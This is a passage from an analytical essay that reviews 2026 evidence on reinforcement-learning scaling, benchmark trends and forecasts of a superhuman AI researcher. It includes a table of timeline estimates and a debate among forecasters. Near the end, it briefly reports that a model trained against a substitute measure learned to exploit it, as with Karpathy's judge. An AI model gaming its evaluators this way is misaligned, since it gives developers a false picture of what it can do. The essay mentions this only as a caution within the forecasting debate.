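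The limit on RL also rose, because OpenAI returned to larger pre-training runs with GPT-6, so the claim that pre-training would not resume its pace was wrong for that company. A developer that matches its RL compute to a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP can use ten times as much RL as one that matches a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Greenblatt had allowed for this by asking whether pre-training was "mostly dead" or whether GPT-4.5 had been too small a step with too little effective RL.

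### What happened to overall progress

The forecasts that allowed for a slowdown did not specify when it would show in benchmark scores, but a slowdown soon after RL caught up with pre-training should have appeared by late 2026. Instead, the ECI record rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, as fast as before. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the recalculated index, above the trend that reasoning models followed before GPT-6 Astra.

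Ord's expectation of a jump or two is hard to judge. The record rose about as much from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 as it had between June and December 2024, but in small steps and partly through better base models. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress contributed more than compute fits Ord's view that compute had become a weaker source of progress. Someone could therefore be right about compute and still be surprised by how fast models improved.

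Greenblatt's September post allows a more precise test. He extrapolated that, in three years, models would complete half of the self-contained, checkable tasks that take professionals a month, which implies that time horizons would double about every six months. METR's estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos, eight months apart, imply a doubling time of less than four months. The forecast was therefore probably too slow, but this isn't certain, because the low end of METR's range for Mythos would give a doubling time of about six and a half months.

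The model by Whitfill and colleagues can't be tested against a slowdown in compute until about 2028, when the slowdown is expected. But its assumption that time horizons grow at a constant rate already looks doubtful, since they have grown faster in recent years. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's speed-up. That is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between growth in compute and growth in time horizons, unless Anthropic's compute for experiments grew much faster.

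Developers did start using more varied environments. SemiAnalysis describes copies of Slack, Salesforce and Gmail in which agents practise office work, and lists Mechanize among the many companies building them. Developers can combine these copies into longer tasks, for example by having a simulated colleague request a change halfway through a programming job. These environments fit the shift that Barnett and colleagues predicted, but do not show that anyone reached their 10,000-year target or that replication training became common.

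It is less clear whether reinforcement learning also made models more general. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding, and that these models are now useful in many other fields. But Patel also calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, because it can solve Millennium Prize problems yet can't work as a video editor. A fair test of the Mechanize forecast would give successive models tasks unlike any of their training environments and measure whether their ability to learn from a few examples jumped.

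Narrow progress can still be fast, as it has been in mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In autumn 2026, an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of this progress came from RL, but the gains in a field with checkable answers were clearly not small. Karpathy's concern about unreliable judges still applies to work that can't be checked automatically.

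### How the question affects current timelines

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI with the research, they expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to delay this further.

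But later evidence shortened their timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's timelines shortened only slightly in August. By 10 November, after METR had published its findings about Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

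They used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Growth in staff's own estimates of AI's help | mid-2028 |

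These methods both depend on what caused the recent speed-up. The straight-line estimate assumes that the recent pace will continue without accelerating further. If that pace came from a late expansion of RL, as nostalgebraist suggested, it could slow once RL ran short of compute, and the estimated date would then be later. The full model depends even more on the cause, because it assumes that AI assistance produced the 1.7-fold speed-up and will keep strengthening. If RL caused the speed-up instead, the reason for the February date would no longer hold.

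Dwarkesh Patel's forecast also changed in autumn 2026. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main argument is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at. Developers benefit from any training recipe that works, whereas mathematicians want to understand why a result is true. On this view, RL that improves AI in only a few subjects can still bring broad progress if AI research is one of them.

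Cindy Wu objects that much of the work in AI research lies in choosing a measure that models can't exploit. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as pre-training loss on held-out text or how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. His reply is stronger for pre-training than for RL, because loss doesn't capture what RL adds, and a model trained to score well on a substitute may learn to exploit it, as happened with Karpathy's judge.

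Ege Erdil, who wrote the Mechanize forecast with two others and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil says he and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether AI could greatly accelerate its own development with roughly fixed compute and non-synthetic data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because, he argues, the evidence doesn't show that this acceleration would continue for many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

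Erdil expects a jump from RL but still has long timelines. Patel stresses how narrow current models are but expects superintelligence by 2030. Their forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how much additional compute better AI can replace in research. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.
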